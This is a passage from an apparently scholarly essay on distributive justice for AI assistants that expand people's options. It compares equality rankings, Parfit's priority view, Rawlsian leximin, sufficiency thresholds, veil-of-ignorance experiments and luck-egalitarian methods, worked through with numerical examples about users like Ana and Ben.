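| 0 | −1 | A smaller gap between the most and the fewest |

The last row corresponds to one of Kranich's rankings. The weights therefore show how much loss of total expansion a ranking allows for the sake of equality. At a weight of −1, the best-off person's options count against the group, which is hard to reconcile with an AI whose purpose is to expand options.

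The shared-options family uses the same formula, but n₃ is now the number of options that all three people have, n₂ the number that at least two have, and n₁ the number that at least one has. With both weights at 0, only options that everyone has matter. With w₂ = 0 and w₁ = −1, the score falls by one for every option that some but not all of them have. With both weights at 1, the score is the total number of options people have, counting each option once for every person who has it. Both families include this sum as a special case.

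### Does the starting point matter?

Both families include an independence condition. Making the same change to two profiles must leave their ranking unchanged, as long as the change doesn't reverse who is better off. As a result, a given change is either good everywhere or bad everywhere. In *Ranking Opportunity Profiles through Dependent Evaluation of Policies*, Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester (2011) argue that whether a change is good should depend on where people started.

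Suppose an AI can give one new option each to two people and three to a third. If all three start with 10 options, they no longer have equal numbers afterward, but 11, 11 and 13. If the first two start with 1 option each and the third with 10, the first two double their options to 2 each, while the third goes to 13. The gap between the most and the fewest grows by two in both cases, so Kranich's ranking places the result below the starting point each time. A ranking based only on the size of the smallest set places it above the starting point in both cases.

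Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester replace independence with two other conditions. One is that a change which makes a more equal profile no less equal must not make a less equal profile worse. The other is that combining two profiles with no options in common must produce something between the two in equality. These conditions, with the basic ones, lead to scores based on each person's share of the total:

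S = (smallest share) + w × (middle share)

where w is between 0 and 1. In the example, the smallest share falls from 33% to 31% when everyone starts equal, but rises from 8% to 12% when they start with 1, 1 and 10. So the same change makes things less equal in one case and more equal in the other, which seems right.

The drawback is that the score doesn't measure how much people have overall. If everyone's options double, all the shares stay the same. An AI that maximized this score would have no reason to double everyone's options, even if doing so had no downside. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester present their scores as measures of equality, and an assistant that used one would need a separate reason to expand options at all.

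### A world without envy

All of these rankings compare lists of options without using people's preferences. In *The distribution of opportunities* (1995), Kranich instead takes each person's preferences over option sets as given. A profile, which assigns each person an option set, is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's set than their own. Envy in this sense doesn't require resentment. Economists use a similar test for dividing goods.

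Kranich starts from four deliberately weak principles. Under three of them, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off can count as a clear improvement, but only when it doesn't conflict with other social aims. Under the fourth, when one person is identifiably the worst off, gains to others are a clear improvement only if that person also gains, however little. Kranich proves that the best profiles under these principles must be envy-free. These profiles may still leave some people with fewer options than they could have had without making anyone else worse off.

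These modest premises lead to a strong conclusion. Suppose an AI could teach Ben a skill without making Ana worse off, and could do nothing to help her. Under the fourth principle, teaching Ben does not count as a clear improvement if Ana is the worst off. Someone who thinks the AI should obviously teach Ben has a reason to reject that principle, however undemanding it seems.

The envy test needs less information than comparing how much people value their options. The AI only has to find out whether Ana would exchange her set for Ben's, and it could ask her. But the test reintroduces preferences, which may adapt to what is available. If Ana has never had the chance to go to university, she might not envy someone who can go, and the distribution would then pass the test.

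### Ana and Ben again

To apply these rankings to Ana and Ben, we need to know their options. Suppose again that Ana can see a doctor or visit her sister, while Ben has his eight restaurant tables, and that all the restaurants have room for more people. The AI has time for one of the following actions.

| What the AI does | Ana, Ben | Difference in size | Shared options | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
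| Nothing | 2, 8 | 6 | 0 | 20% |
| Offers Ana a table at one of Ben's restaurants | 3, 8 | 5 | 1 | 27% |
| Offers Ana a swimming lesson | 3, 8 | 5 | 0 | 27% |
| Offers Ben a doctor's appointment | 2, 9 | 7 | 1 | 18% |
| Cancels one of Ben's tables | 2, 7 | 5 | 0 | 22% |

An assistant that minimized the difference in size would be as willing to cancel one of Ben's tables as to help Ana in either way. An assistant that maximized Ana's share would rather help Ana, but it would still prefer cancelling a table to doing nothing.

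An assistant that maximized the number of shared options would have no preference between offering Ana a table and offering Ben a doctor's appointment, even though Ben already has four times as many options as Ana. If it broke ties by minimizing the difference between how many options each person has, it would help Ana. But if it had time either to give Ben both of Ana's options or to give Ana one of Ben's, it would help Ben, because that would create two shared options instead of one.

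Under Ok and Kranich's Lorenz comparison, only the restaurant table for Ana definitely makes the profile more equal. The comparison can't rank the swimming lesson against doing nothing, because neither person had the lesson as an option before. This is a serious gap for an assistant that can create new options as well as copy existing ones.

An assistant that tried to remove envy might not help Ana at all. She may prefer her doctor and her sister to any number of restaurants, while Ben, if he is ill, might trade all eight tables for her two options. In that case the AI should offer Ben the doctor's appointment, even though he is better off by every count of their options.

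## Priority to people with the fewest options

An assistant that minimizes the gap between Ana's options and Ben's can do so by cancelling one of Ben's restaurant reservations, even if nobody else will use the table. Few people would call that an improvement. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that cases like this count against valuing equality for its own sake, and that many people who think they care about equality really care about the worse-off. An assistant built on that idea would give extra weight to Ana's gains because she has few options, but it would not count taking options from Ben and giving them to no one as an improvement.

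### The levelling-down objection

The argument against equality has three premises:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes things better in at least one respect, however it happens.
2. Someone can remove an inequality by taking things from the better-off without benefiting anyone.
3. Doing this does not make things better in any respect.

It follows that inequality is not bad in itself, although it can have bad effects, such as putting some people in the power of others.

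In Parfit's harshest example, some people can see and others can't. Blinding everyone would remove the inequality, so someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that this would be better in one respect. Egalitarians can reply that they would never recommend it, because they also care how well people's lives go. But the objection is that blinding everyone would not be better in any respect. This objection applies only when the loss helps nobody, so it doesn't cover the loss of a qualification that is worth more to its holders when fewer people have it.

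Larry Temkin, an egalitarian philosopher, rejects the third premise. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traces its appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He objects that it would be bad if the worst murderers fared better than the kindest saints, even if this was not bad for any of them. If people getting what they deserve can matter even when it benefits no one, perhaps equality can too.

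Parfit answered in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that the objection doesn't need the Slogan. Someone can think it good to punish wrongdoers even when this benefits no one, and still see nothing good in everyone going blind. That seems right, but the argument then rests on a judgement about particular cases, and Temkin doesn't share that judgement. Parfit himself thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

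An assistant can also give weight to equality without ever levelling down. Suppose it scores each outcome by the total number of options minus half the gap between Ana's number and Ben's. Ana starts with 2 options and Ben with 8, so the score is 10 − 3 = 7. Cancelling one of Ben's tables lowers it to 6.5. A new option for Ben raises it to 7.5, and a new option for Ana raises it to 8.5. Parfit calls people who hold this kind of view moderate egalitarians. They think levelling down is better in one respect but always worse overall.

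As long as Ana has fewer options than Ben, counting each of her options as 1.5 and each of his as 0.5 gives the same scores. In *Relative priority*, Buchak (2022) defends a view with this structure, on which the good of the relatively worse-off counts for more although inequality is not bad in itself. So although the objection is a good reason not to make Kranich's ranking an assistant's only objective, it doesn't rule out scores in which equality is one consideration among several.

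### What the priority view changes

According to the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, Ana's claim to assistance comes from having only two options, and it would be just as strong if Ben had never moved in. Heitzig and Potham's P fits this view, because each person's penalty depends only on that person's own power.

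The difference matters most when people have nothing to do with one another. Parfit imagines the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with half its people at a well-being of 100 and the other half at 200. Many people would think it better if everyone were at 140. If their reason is equality, they must hold that inequality is bad even when nobody on either side knows about it. The priority view gives a simpler explanation, that a gain of 40 for the worse-off can count for more than a loss of 60 for the better-off. Under this view, designers of a system that talks separately with millions of people could compare users without first deciding which of them belong to the same community.

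Treating equality as a duty of whoever distributes things also avoids levelling down. Parfit describes someone who is about to hand out equal shares when the wind scatters them unequally. If the only reason for equal shares was to avoid favouritism, there is nothing to put right, because nobody chose who got more. An assistant with only this duty would split its time equally between Ana and Ben, even though she started with 2 options and he started with 8.

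The priority view needs units of benefit that are worth the same to everyone. Parfit stipulates such units and warns that resources don't qualify, because they usually do more for people who are worse off. Options are probably more like resources. If gaining a third option would improve Ana's life more than gaining a ninth would improve Ben's, even someone who only added up benefits would help her first. Designers who measure options in bits and then give extra weight to the worse-off should therefore check that they aren't favouring Ana twice for the same reason.

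### Ten hours of help

Parfit leaves it to judgement how much extra weight the worse-off should get, and the amount can easily decide a case. Suppose an assistant has ten hours. It can spend them on Ana, who has two options and would gain only one more because her needs are hard to meet, or on nine neighbours, who have eight options each and would each gain ten more.

Helping Ana is justified only if one more option for her outweighs 90 more for people who already have four times as many as she does. In bits, the neighbours would gain 10.5 in total and Ana would gain 0.58, so each of her bits would have to count more than 18 times as much as one of theirs. When ξ = 1, an assistant that maximizes P helps the neighbours, because the penalties add up to 1 if it helps them and about 1.46 if it helps Ana. When ξ = 2, it helps Ana. Both settings are versions of the priority view, so accepting the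 view doesn't settle whom the assistant should help.

### Absolute priority

John Rawls defended a much stronger principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. An assistant that followed it would give Ana the ten hours whether there were nine neighbours or nine thousand.

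Rawls intended the difference principle for the basic structure of society, not for cases like an AI assistant dividing its help among users. He applied it alongside equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and to typical members of the worst-off group instead of individuals. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that philosophers disagree about whether the basic structure includes private companies or only institutions with legal power to coerce. Someone could consistently want the principle to govern the tax system but not how an assistant divides its help.

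Parfit also found that Rawls gave three answers about what to do when nobody can help the worst-off. Suppose two people have two options each, and the AI can give more to just one of them. In one passage, Rawls prefers to leave them equal. A diagram implies that both outcomes are equally good, and another passage implies that the AI should help one of them. Parfit thought the last answer, which leximin also implies, fitted Rawls's main arguments best.

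Philippe Van Parijs applied leximin directly to freedom in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He defined real freedom to include the means, as well as the right, to do whatever a person might want to do. He argued that a free society should first protect people's security and self-ownership, then give those with the least opportunity as much as possible. He concluded that it should pay everyone the highest basic income it can sustain. His view is unusually close to option expansion because what a person "might want" includes goals they don't have now. In the ten-hour case, Ana would get the time under leximin of real freedom if she has the least opportunity.

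An income can't make up for every disadvantage, so Van Parijs added a test called undominated diversity, which he adapted from the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman. It compares people's whole endowments, including their talents and disabilities. One person's endowment dominates another's if everyone, judging by their own idea of a good life, would prefer the first. Society should then compensate the disadvantaged person until at least one person no longer prefers the other endowment.

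If all the neighbours in Ana's building have both of her options and six more, everyone will probably prefer their sets to hers, and this test entitles her to extra help. If she has a doctor's appointment and they have only restaurant tables, a single ill neighbour who would rather have her set is enough to defeat her claim. This test is therefore much harder to fail than the envy test, which depends only on whether Ana herself would swap. Van Parijs requires the dissenting preference to be genuine, but one unusual person could still deprive many others of compensation. When an option set does fail, though, the AI can be confident that its owner is worse off without measuring anyone's options in bits.

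### Having enough

Some philosophers think what matters is whether people have enough. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt imagines ten people who each need five units of a medicine or food to survive, when only forty units exist. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Frankfurt concludes that it is not important in itself for people to have the same amount, only for each of them to have enough.

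Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, limits the priority view with a threshold. In Crisp's example, fine wine can go to one of two groups in Beverly Hills, one rich and the other even richer. The priority view favours the less rich group, even though nobody would feel compassion for them. Crisp proposes that people have a special claim only while they are badly off enough to warrant compassion. Among people below that threshold, the worse-off count for more, and any non-trivial gain to people below it takes priority over any gain to people above it. So if Ana is below the threshold, she gets the ten hours unless her extra option is trivial.

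Economists who measure poverty have ways of turning a threshold into a score. An AI could use the same methods to measure option poverty, which means having fewer options than some minimum z. The headcount is the share of people below the minimum:

H = (number of people below z) / (number of people)

The poverty gap also measures how far people fall below the threshold z. Each person's shortfall is (z − their options) / z, or zero if they have at least z, and the gap is the average shortfall across the whole group. This table shows both measures for the ten-hour case.

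| Minimum | At the start | If the AI helps Ana | If it helps the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 options | Headcount 10%, gap 3.3% | Headcount 0%, gap 0% | No change |
| 4 options | Headcount 10%, gap 5% | Headcount 10%, gap 2.5% | No change |
| 10 options | Headcount 100%, gap 26% | Headcount 100%, gap 25% | Headcount 10%, gap 8% |

With a minimum of 2, nobody is below it, so neither measure gives the AI a reason to help anyone. With a minimum of 3, both measures favour helping Ana. With a minimum of 4, the headcount is the same whoever the AI helps, because one more option would still leave Ana below the minimum. With a minimum of 10, both measures favour helping the neighbours. Thresholds therefore don't reliably protect the worst-off, and a high minimum can be bad for Ana even though it sounds generous.

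The headcount also rewards an AI for taking options from the very worst-off. Suppose the minimum is 4, Ana has 2 options and a neighbour has 3. If the AI moved one of Ana's options to the neighbour, the headcount would fall from two people to one. The gap wouldn't change, because the combined shortfall would still be three options. In 1984, Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed squaring each person's shortfall before averaging. Measured in options, the squared shortfalls would rise from 4 + 1 = 5 to 9 + 0 = 9, so the transfer would count as a loss. Among people below the minimum, this measure works much like a priority view.

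Uncertainty complicates thresholds further, because someone can meet the minimum on average and still end up with no options. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines the threshold view as requiring everyone to reach the minimum in expectation. By that definition, a resident with equal chances of having 8 options or none meets a minimum of 4.

### A risk to one person and a conflict between two

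Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that the priority view treats a risk within one person's life like a conflict between two people. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, explain the objection with a family that must move either to the city, where a disabled child can get medical support, or to the country, where an able-bodied child would thrive.

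| | Disabled child | Able-bodied child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | 50 |
| Country | 20 | 90 |

The country has the higher total, but a strong enough priority for the worse-off favours the city. Multiplying the two numbers, for example, gives 2,000 for the city and 1,800 for the country.

Now suppose there is only one child, who is equally likely to turn out disabled or able-bodied, and her possible futures have the same four values as before. The country gives her an expected 55 units and the city 45. If a stranger chose the country and she turned out to be disabled, the stranger could tell her that the country had been the better bet for her. Nobody could say this to the disabled sibling in the two-child case, who never stood to gain from the country. The priority view ranks the moves the same way in both cases, so it seems to miss this difference.

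Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power behaves the same way when its exponents are all 1. Suppose that next month Ana will have either 2 options or 8, with equal probability. The AI can prepare for the bad case, raising 2 to 4, or for the good case, raising 8 to 32. It prepares for the bad case, just as it would help Ana instead of Ben if she had 2 options and he had 8. But preparing for the good case would give her more options on average (17 instead of 6) and more bits (3 instead of 2.5).

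Parfit replied with an intermediate case. One of two men, Tom or Ted, is very badly off and the other is very well off, and each is equally likely to be the badly-off one. We can raise the badly-off man from 10 to 20 or the well-off man from 80 to 91. Helping the well-off man gives each of them a slightly higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50, but Otsuka agrees that we should help the badly-off man. Yet Tom's prospects are the same as they would be if Ted didn't exist. If Tom turns out badly off, it is hard to see why he should accept "it was a good bet for you" as a justification when he is alone but not when Ted is there.

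One possible answer is that with two people, someone is certain to be badly off while the other gains. Parfit thought this made no difference, because an effect good enough to justify an act when it is certain should also justify the act when it is merely likely. His reply seems fair, though many people will still feel that taking a risk with one person's future is different from making one person bear the burden of another's luck.

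Agmon and Hitchens defend the priority view differently, accepting that the two cases differ but explaining the difference by autonomy. If the child would choose the country for herself, respect for her choice is a reason to send her there, and someone who gives priority to the worse-off can also value autonomy. Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to rule out this explanation by assuming that the child is too young to have well-informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens reply that the welfare numbers must then come from a list of things that are good for everyone, regardless of what they want, and that many supporters of the priority view reject such lists.

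This defence suits an AI that can ask Ana which risk she prefers. It is weaker for one that can't, because option counts ignore what people want. Designers could instead build the distinction into Heitzig and Potham's formula. If they lower ρ, the exponent for uncertainty, from 1 to 0.2 and leave the other exponents at 1, the AI prepares for Ana's good case when she is the only person involved, but still helps her instead of Ben when both are involved. They would then have to accept Parfit's challenge about Tom.

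### What people chose behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls argued that principles are fair if people would choose them behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. He expected people to put the worst-off first, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximize the average. In the ten-hour case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten residents could expect to gain 9 options if the AI helped the neighbours and 0.1 if it helped Ana.

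Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested the idea with an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed data from 2,101 after comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, in fields with either many trees or few. The other members were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Participants chose whether an AI that could add to the harvest would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense fields. Some knew their own field when they chose, and the rest chose behind the veil, without knowing it.

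Most people behind the veil told the AI to help the worst-off. *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023), a summary by two of the researchers, puts the share at almost 75%. Its description of the chart gives inconsistent figures for participants who knew their position, almost 25% in one place and roughly half the veil group's rate in another. In the paper's first study, which had 239 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as among those who knew their position. In the two largest studies, with 890 and 891 participants, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The 891-person study included a version in which people steered a character around the fields.

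The wording of the rules seems to have mattered. In the fifth study, 235 people saw charts of the results labeled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of descriptions, and the veil had no significant effect. The researchers summarize the pattern as holding in all five versions, which doesn't match this result. A rule described as helping the most disadvantaged may attract people partly because it sounds kind.

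Participants also explained their choices. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just picked the rule for disadvantaged players will naturally describe it as fair. In the fourth study, the 253 participants knew that the others were bots, so no other person could benefit, yet the veil still made them more likely to choose the rule for disadvantaged players. Caution about their own outcomes could explain this at least as well as concern for others.

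The choice to help the worst-off was more stable when people had made it behind the veil. In the second study, participants chose again for a new field. Among those who would now do better under the other rule, 66% of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their position. For people who had chosen to maximize the harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%.

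In Nautilus, the researchers called the work "only a proof of concept" with a fairly small group of people in the UK. Participants also had only two rules to choose from. In an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students considered four rules for dividing income, including one that maximized the average above a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues note that this earlier research found support for such mixed rules, and suggest offering them for AI too. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) has since adapted the experiment for groups of AI agents. This can show how models reason about fairness, but not what people want from those models.

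In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants chose between distributions of life satisfaction without knowing their own place in them. Their aversion to inequality was unrelated to their politics, which agrees with the harvesting studies.

People's views about letting an AI allocate things seem to depend on what is at stake. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes a 2024 experiment in which 64% of participants preferred to have an algorithm rather than a person decide how much they earned from a set of tasks, although they were happier with decisions made by people.

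The results for welfare benefits are less encouraging. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked 987 Americans to compare human officials with an AI that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. Those answering for themselves accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections in exchange for a decision one week sooner. Benefit claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to use the AI in all 36 combinations of speed and accuracy. Many participants in the UK preferred human caseworkers even if the AI was equally fast and accurate, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. So the people a priority rule is meant to help may be the least willing to have an AI apply it, and averaging choices made behind a veil of ignorance can hide this.

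### Worst off in what?

Who is worst off depends on which options an AI counts. Suppose Clara is wealthy and uses a wheelchair. The lift in her building is broken, so she can reach only two of its twenty rooms. Dev, who is poor, can reach all twenty and choose among 500 television channels, but he can't afford a dentist or a train ticket.

If a robot's model covers only the building, Clara is clearly worse off. If the model counts every outcome equally, Dev's channels alone are worth about 9 bits, and he might seem better off than many rich people. A measure of what people could attain if they tried would also include everything Clara could buy, which would probably put her far ahead even though she still couldn't get upstairs.

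Parfit distinguishes between people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off now, and people whose needs are more urgent. He imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that affects the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor, when everyone agrees that the holidays would be the greater benefit. Someone who would treat the illness first is giving priority to a kind of need, not to the people who are worse off. Parfit treats this as a different view, though not an absurd one. It may be the better view for a robot that can only move things around a building, because the robot can repair Clara's access but can't end Dev's poverty. A general assistant that can help with money, health and work has much less reason to ignore the rest of Dev's life.

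Setting a separate minimum for each part of life is one way to keep television channels from hiding poverty. Alkire and Foster developed such a method for measuring poverty, which counts how many areas a person falls short in. Clara falls short in movement around the building, and Dev in health care and travel. If a person must fall short in at least two areas to count as poor, only Dev does. If one is enough, both do. But someone has to choose the areas, which brings back the list of valuable things that Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid.

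Even an agreed definition can be hard to apply. *AllotNet* (2026) cites the Novissi programme in Togo, which used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households for aid. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of them, and 53% of the households it selected were not among the poorest. With errors of that size, an assistant that gave absolute priority to whoever its model ranked last could easily spend all ten hours on the wrong person. The nine neighbours would then have given up 90 options without helping the person who had the fewest.

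## Responsibility, luck and lost options

Ana grew up with two options and still has two. Her neighbour Eric had eight until last year, when he put his savings into a friend's restaurant and it failed. He now has two as well, and the AI has time to help only Ana or Eric. Under P, leximin and the priority view, they have equal claims to help because their histories don't count. Many people would help Ana first, since Eric took a risk he could have declined.

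Luck egalitarianism offers a reason for this preference. It is the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck rather than from choices people are responsible for. Its supporters disagree about which misfortunes count as luck and what people should have an equal chance of getting.

### Brute luck and option luck

In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out when the person could have foreseen the risk and declined it. ("Option" here means the choice to gamble, not an outcome the person could bring about.) Brute luck is chance that doesn't come from such a gamble. In an example from Boston Review, a truck hits a pedestrian. This is bad brute luck if the truck ran a red light while the pedestrian was on the crossing, but bad option luck if the pedestrian was jaywalking.

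Dworkin held that people who start with fair shares have no claim to compensation for bad option luck. So Ana has a claim, and Eric has none if his original share was fair. If Eric had lost his options in a fire, that would normally be brute luck, but on Dworkin's view affordable insurance turns brute luck into option luck, because people can then choose whether to bear the risk. The AI would need to know whether Eric had a fire and whether he could have bought insurance against it.

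Dworkin also used insurance to decide how much the lucky owe the unlucky. He imagined people buying insurance against bad luck at birth before they knew what talents and disabilities they would have. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, show that this approach can favor the lucky. Suppose one person is healthy and another gets half as much welfare from the same money because of a disability. If both are only moderately averse to risk, the insurance they would choose leaves two-thirds of the money with the healthy person, who gets more welfare from it. When Dworkin heard this example at a conference in 1985, he answered that he wouldn't use the insurance approach in such cases. Roemer and Trannoy reply that nobody could say in advance which cases those are.

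In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey rejects the idea of option luck and argues that nobody should ever be held responsible for being lucky or unlucky. Suppose two people with eight options each bet six of them on a coin toss. The winner has 14 and the loser has 2, although both made the same choice. Fleurbaey would hold them responsible for deciding to gamble but not for the toss, and would give everyone who takes the same kind of risk the average result, which here is eight options each.

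Roemer and Trannoy object that this defeats the purpose of gambling, since people who enjoy risk could no longer take any. The objection is good when someone bets for the thrill, but weaker in Eric's case, because he probably wanted the restaurant to succeed and would have been glad to share the risk.

### Who should pay for an expensive taste?

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man with several children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. If the father wants all his children to be equally happy, both the blind child and the playboy have a claim to extra money. Dworkin thought people should have equal resources instead. He counted physical and mental powers as resources, so on his view the blind child still has a claim but the playboy doesn't.

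Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, agrees that people shouldn't get more money just because they have chosen costly tastes. But he keeps welfare as the measure, defined as satisfying the preferences a person would have after careful reflection, and argues for equal opportunities to achieve it. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, proposes equal access to advantage, which includes both welfare and resources.

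Cohen's examples show how the three views differ. Louis has taught himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs. Paul can afford fishing but can't help hating it, and he loves photography, which is too expensive for him. Jude had very cheap tastes until he read Hemingway and developed a love of bullfights. In invented numbers, most people need 10 units of money to reach an average level of welfare, while Jude used to need 4 and now needs 6.

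| | Extra money for Louis? | Extra money for Paul? | Money for Jude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | No | No | 10 |
| Arneson | No | Yes | 4 |
| Cohen | No | Yes | At least 6, but less than 10 |

Dworkin would give Jude the same resources as everyone else. According to Cohen, Arneson's principle would keep Jude poor, because he could have stayed content with little. Cohen sees no injustice in giving Jude enough for a trip to Spain, since he would still have less money than other people and no more welfare.

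An AI that maximizes individual power treats Paul's case as Dworkin does, because it gives fishing and photography the same weight. Arneson makes a similar complaint about Sen's capabilities. Being able to eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk doesn't improve the life of someone who will never want to eat there.

Another of Cohen's examples shows that option counts also leave out how painful an option is to use. A man can move his arms unusually well, but he suffers severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Cohen says that moving them is costly for him but not difficult. Individual power measures only how likely he is to succeed if he tries, so his score would be the same with or without the medicine. An AI that relied on this measure could overlook someone who has plenty of options but can't use any of them without pain.

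The man's legs are also paralysed, and Cohen thinks he should have a wheelchair however cheerful he is. This counts against measuring everything by satisfaction. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson replies that the solution is a better account of welfare, one that doesn't depend only on a person's own attitudes, and that equal opportunity for welfare is still the right aim. Cohen's idea of advantage now includes very different things, and he admits that he can't say systematically what counts as an advantage.

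### Equal prospects at the start of adulthood

To compare opportunities, Arneson imagines each person's possible lives as a decision tree. Each choice at the start of adulthood has several possible results, each with its own probability, and each result leads to further choices. Two people have equivalent trees if their best plans have the same expected welfare, their second-best plans do too, and so on.

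Suppose Ana can either take a shop job worth 6 units of welfare or train as a nurse, with an equal chance of ending up with 12 or 6. Ben can take the same shop job or join a family firm for a certain 9. Their best plans are both worth 9 on average and their second-best plans are both worth 6, so their trees are equivalent.

But Ana may have to complete a complicated grant application to start her training, while Ben only has to call his uncle. Arneson therefore requires people's decision trees to be effectively equivalent, allowing for differences in their ability to find and follow a good plan. Society can compensate people with money, or make mistakes less likely with measures like guardrails at cliff edges and compulsory saving for old age. An assistant that explained the grant application to Ana would serve the same purpose.

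Equal prospects can still lead to very unequal lives. Arneson originally claimed that any remaining inequality would be within people's control, but in the postscript he calls this "obviously false". Lightning can strike one of two people who made equally sensible choices. In an example from Brian Barry, nurses secretly swap newborn babies at random, so every child has the same chance of going home with a rich family, but the society is still full of inequality that nobody chose.

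A stricter version would require everyone who behaves sensibly to reach the same level of welfare. Even this version awkwardly treats the loser of a voluntary high-stakes bet as having had less opportunity than the winner. Arneson calls the choice between the versions "a tricky matter".

### Roemer's method

The economist John Roemer developed a procedure that doesn't require anyone's full life story. It works as follows:

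1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as income, life expectancy or, here, number of options.
2. List the circumstances that people aren't responsible for, and put people with the same circumstances into one type.
3. Within each type, rank people by effort.
4. At each effort rank, find the type with the worst outcome.
5. Average these worst outcomes over all the ranks, and choose the policy with the highest average.

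Ranks matter because circumstances also affect effort. Suppose people whose parents left school early typically spend 10 years in education, and everyone else spends 14. Someone with 12 years has done more than most people in the first group but less than most in the second. Comparing raw years would hold people in the first group responsible for its low average, which none of them chose. Roemer and Trannoy therefore treat two people as having tried equally hard if they rank equally within their own types.

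The economist Dirk Van de gaer proposed a similar rule that reverses the last two steps. It first averages each type's outcomes and then chooses the policy under which the lowest of these averages is highest. The two rules can disagree. Suppose an AI must choose between policies Y and Z, which would leave people with these numbers of options:

| Policy and type | Low effort | Middle effort | High effort | Average |
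|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y, type A | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Y, type B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Z, type A | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Z, type B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under Y, the worst outcomes at the three ranks are 3, 5 and 6, which average 4.67. Under Z they are 1, 5 and 5, which average 3.67, so Roemer's rule chooses Y. Van de gaer's rule compares the worst type's average, which is 4.67 under Y and 5 under Z, so it chooses Z.

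Van de gaer's rule uses a type's average as a measure of the opportunities open to its members. By that measure, Z is perfectly equal. But under Z, people who make equally little effort have one option in type A and five in type B. Under Roemer's rule this is unfair, and type A's advantage at the higher ranks doesn't make up for it. Roemer's answer, Y, seems better in this example. It also gives people more options in total, 32 compared with 30, and leaves the worst-off person with three options instead of one.

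The rules agree when one type does worst at every rank, as type A does under Y. Neither requires the AI to observe effort directly, because Roemer assumes that people in the same type who try harder get better outcomes, so their order by outcome is also their order by effort. But this assumption means that any luck within a type counts as effort.

### Compensating for circumstances without deciding what effort deserves

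Roemer's rule is clear that circumstances shouldn't matter, but much less clear about how much effort should. If everyone belonged to one type, the rule would favour the policy with the highest average, so a policy that gave people 2, 4 and 9 options would beat one that gave them 3, 5 and 6. With the harmonic mean, which corresponds to P with ξ = 1, the second policy would win by about 4.3 to 3.5. Roemer and Trannoy leave this choice open because they have no theory of what effort deserves.

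Fleurbaey and François Maniquet start from a principle about reward. If people have the same circumstances, they should get the same help, however hard they work. This sounds compatible with compensating people for their circumstances, but the two aims can conflict. Suppose each person's number of options is their starting advantage multiplied by their effort, plus any options the AI adds. Without the AI, four people would have:

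| | Effort of 1 | Effort of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting advantage of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Starting advantage of 3 | 3 | 6 |

To make people who try equally hard equally well off, the AI must add two options for the person who has one and four for the person who has two. But those two people had the same start, so the principle of reward requires the AI to give them equal help, and it can't do both.

If the AI has only four options to give, splitting them equally and giving all four to the harder worker are equally good under Roemer's rule, because the worst outcomes at the two effort levels average 3.5 either way. Fleurbaey and Maniquet propose calculating how much help each person would have needed to reach their present position from the worst starting circumstances. If the AI splits the four options equally, the amounts are 2 and 2 for the people with a poor start, and 2 and 4 for the others.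 If it gives all four to the harder worker, one of the amounts is 0. Their rule selects the distribution in which the lowest amount is highest, which here is the equal split.

For an AI assistant, this principle of reward has a practical advantage over full compensation because it doesn't make the amount of help depend on how hard someone seems to be working. Roemer and Trannoy warn that people who apply rules based on effort may forget that circumstances helped produce the effort they observe.

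### Harshness and humiliation

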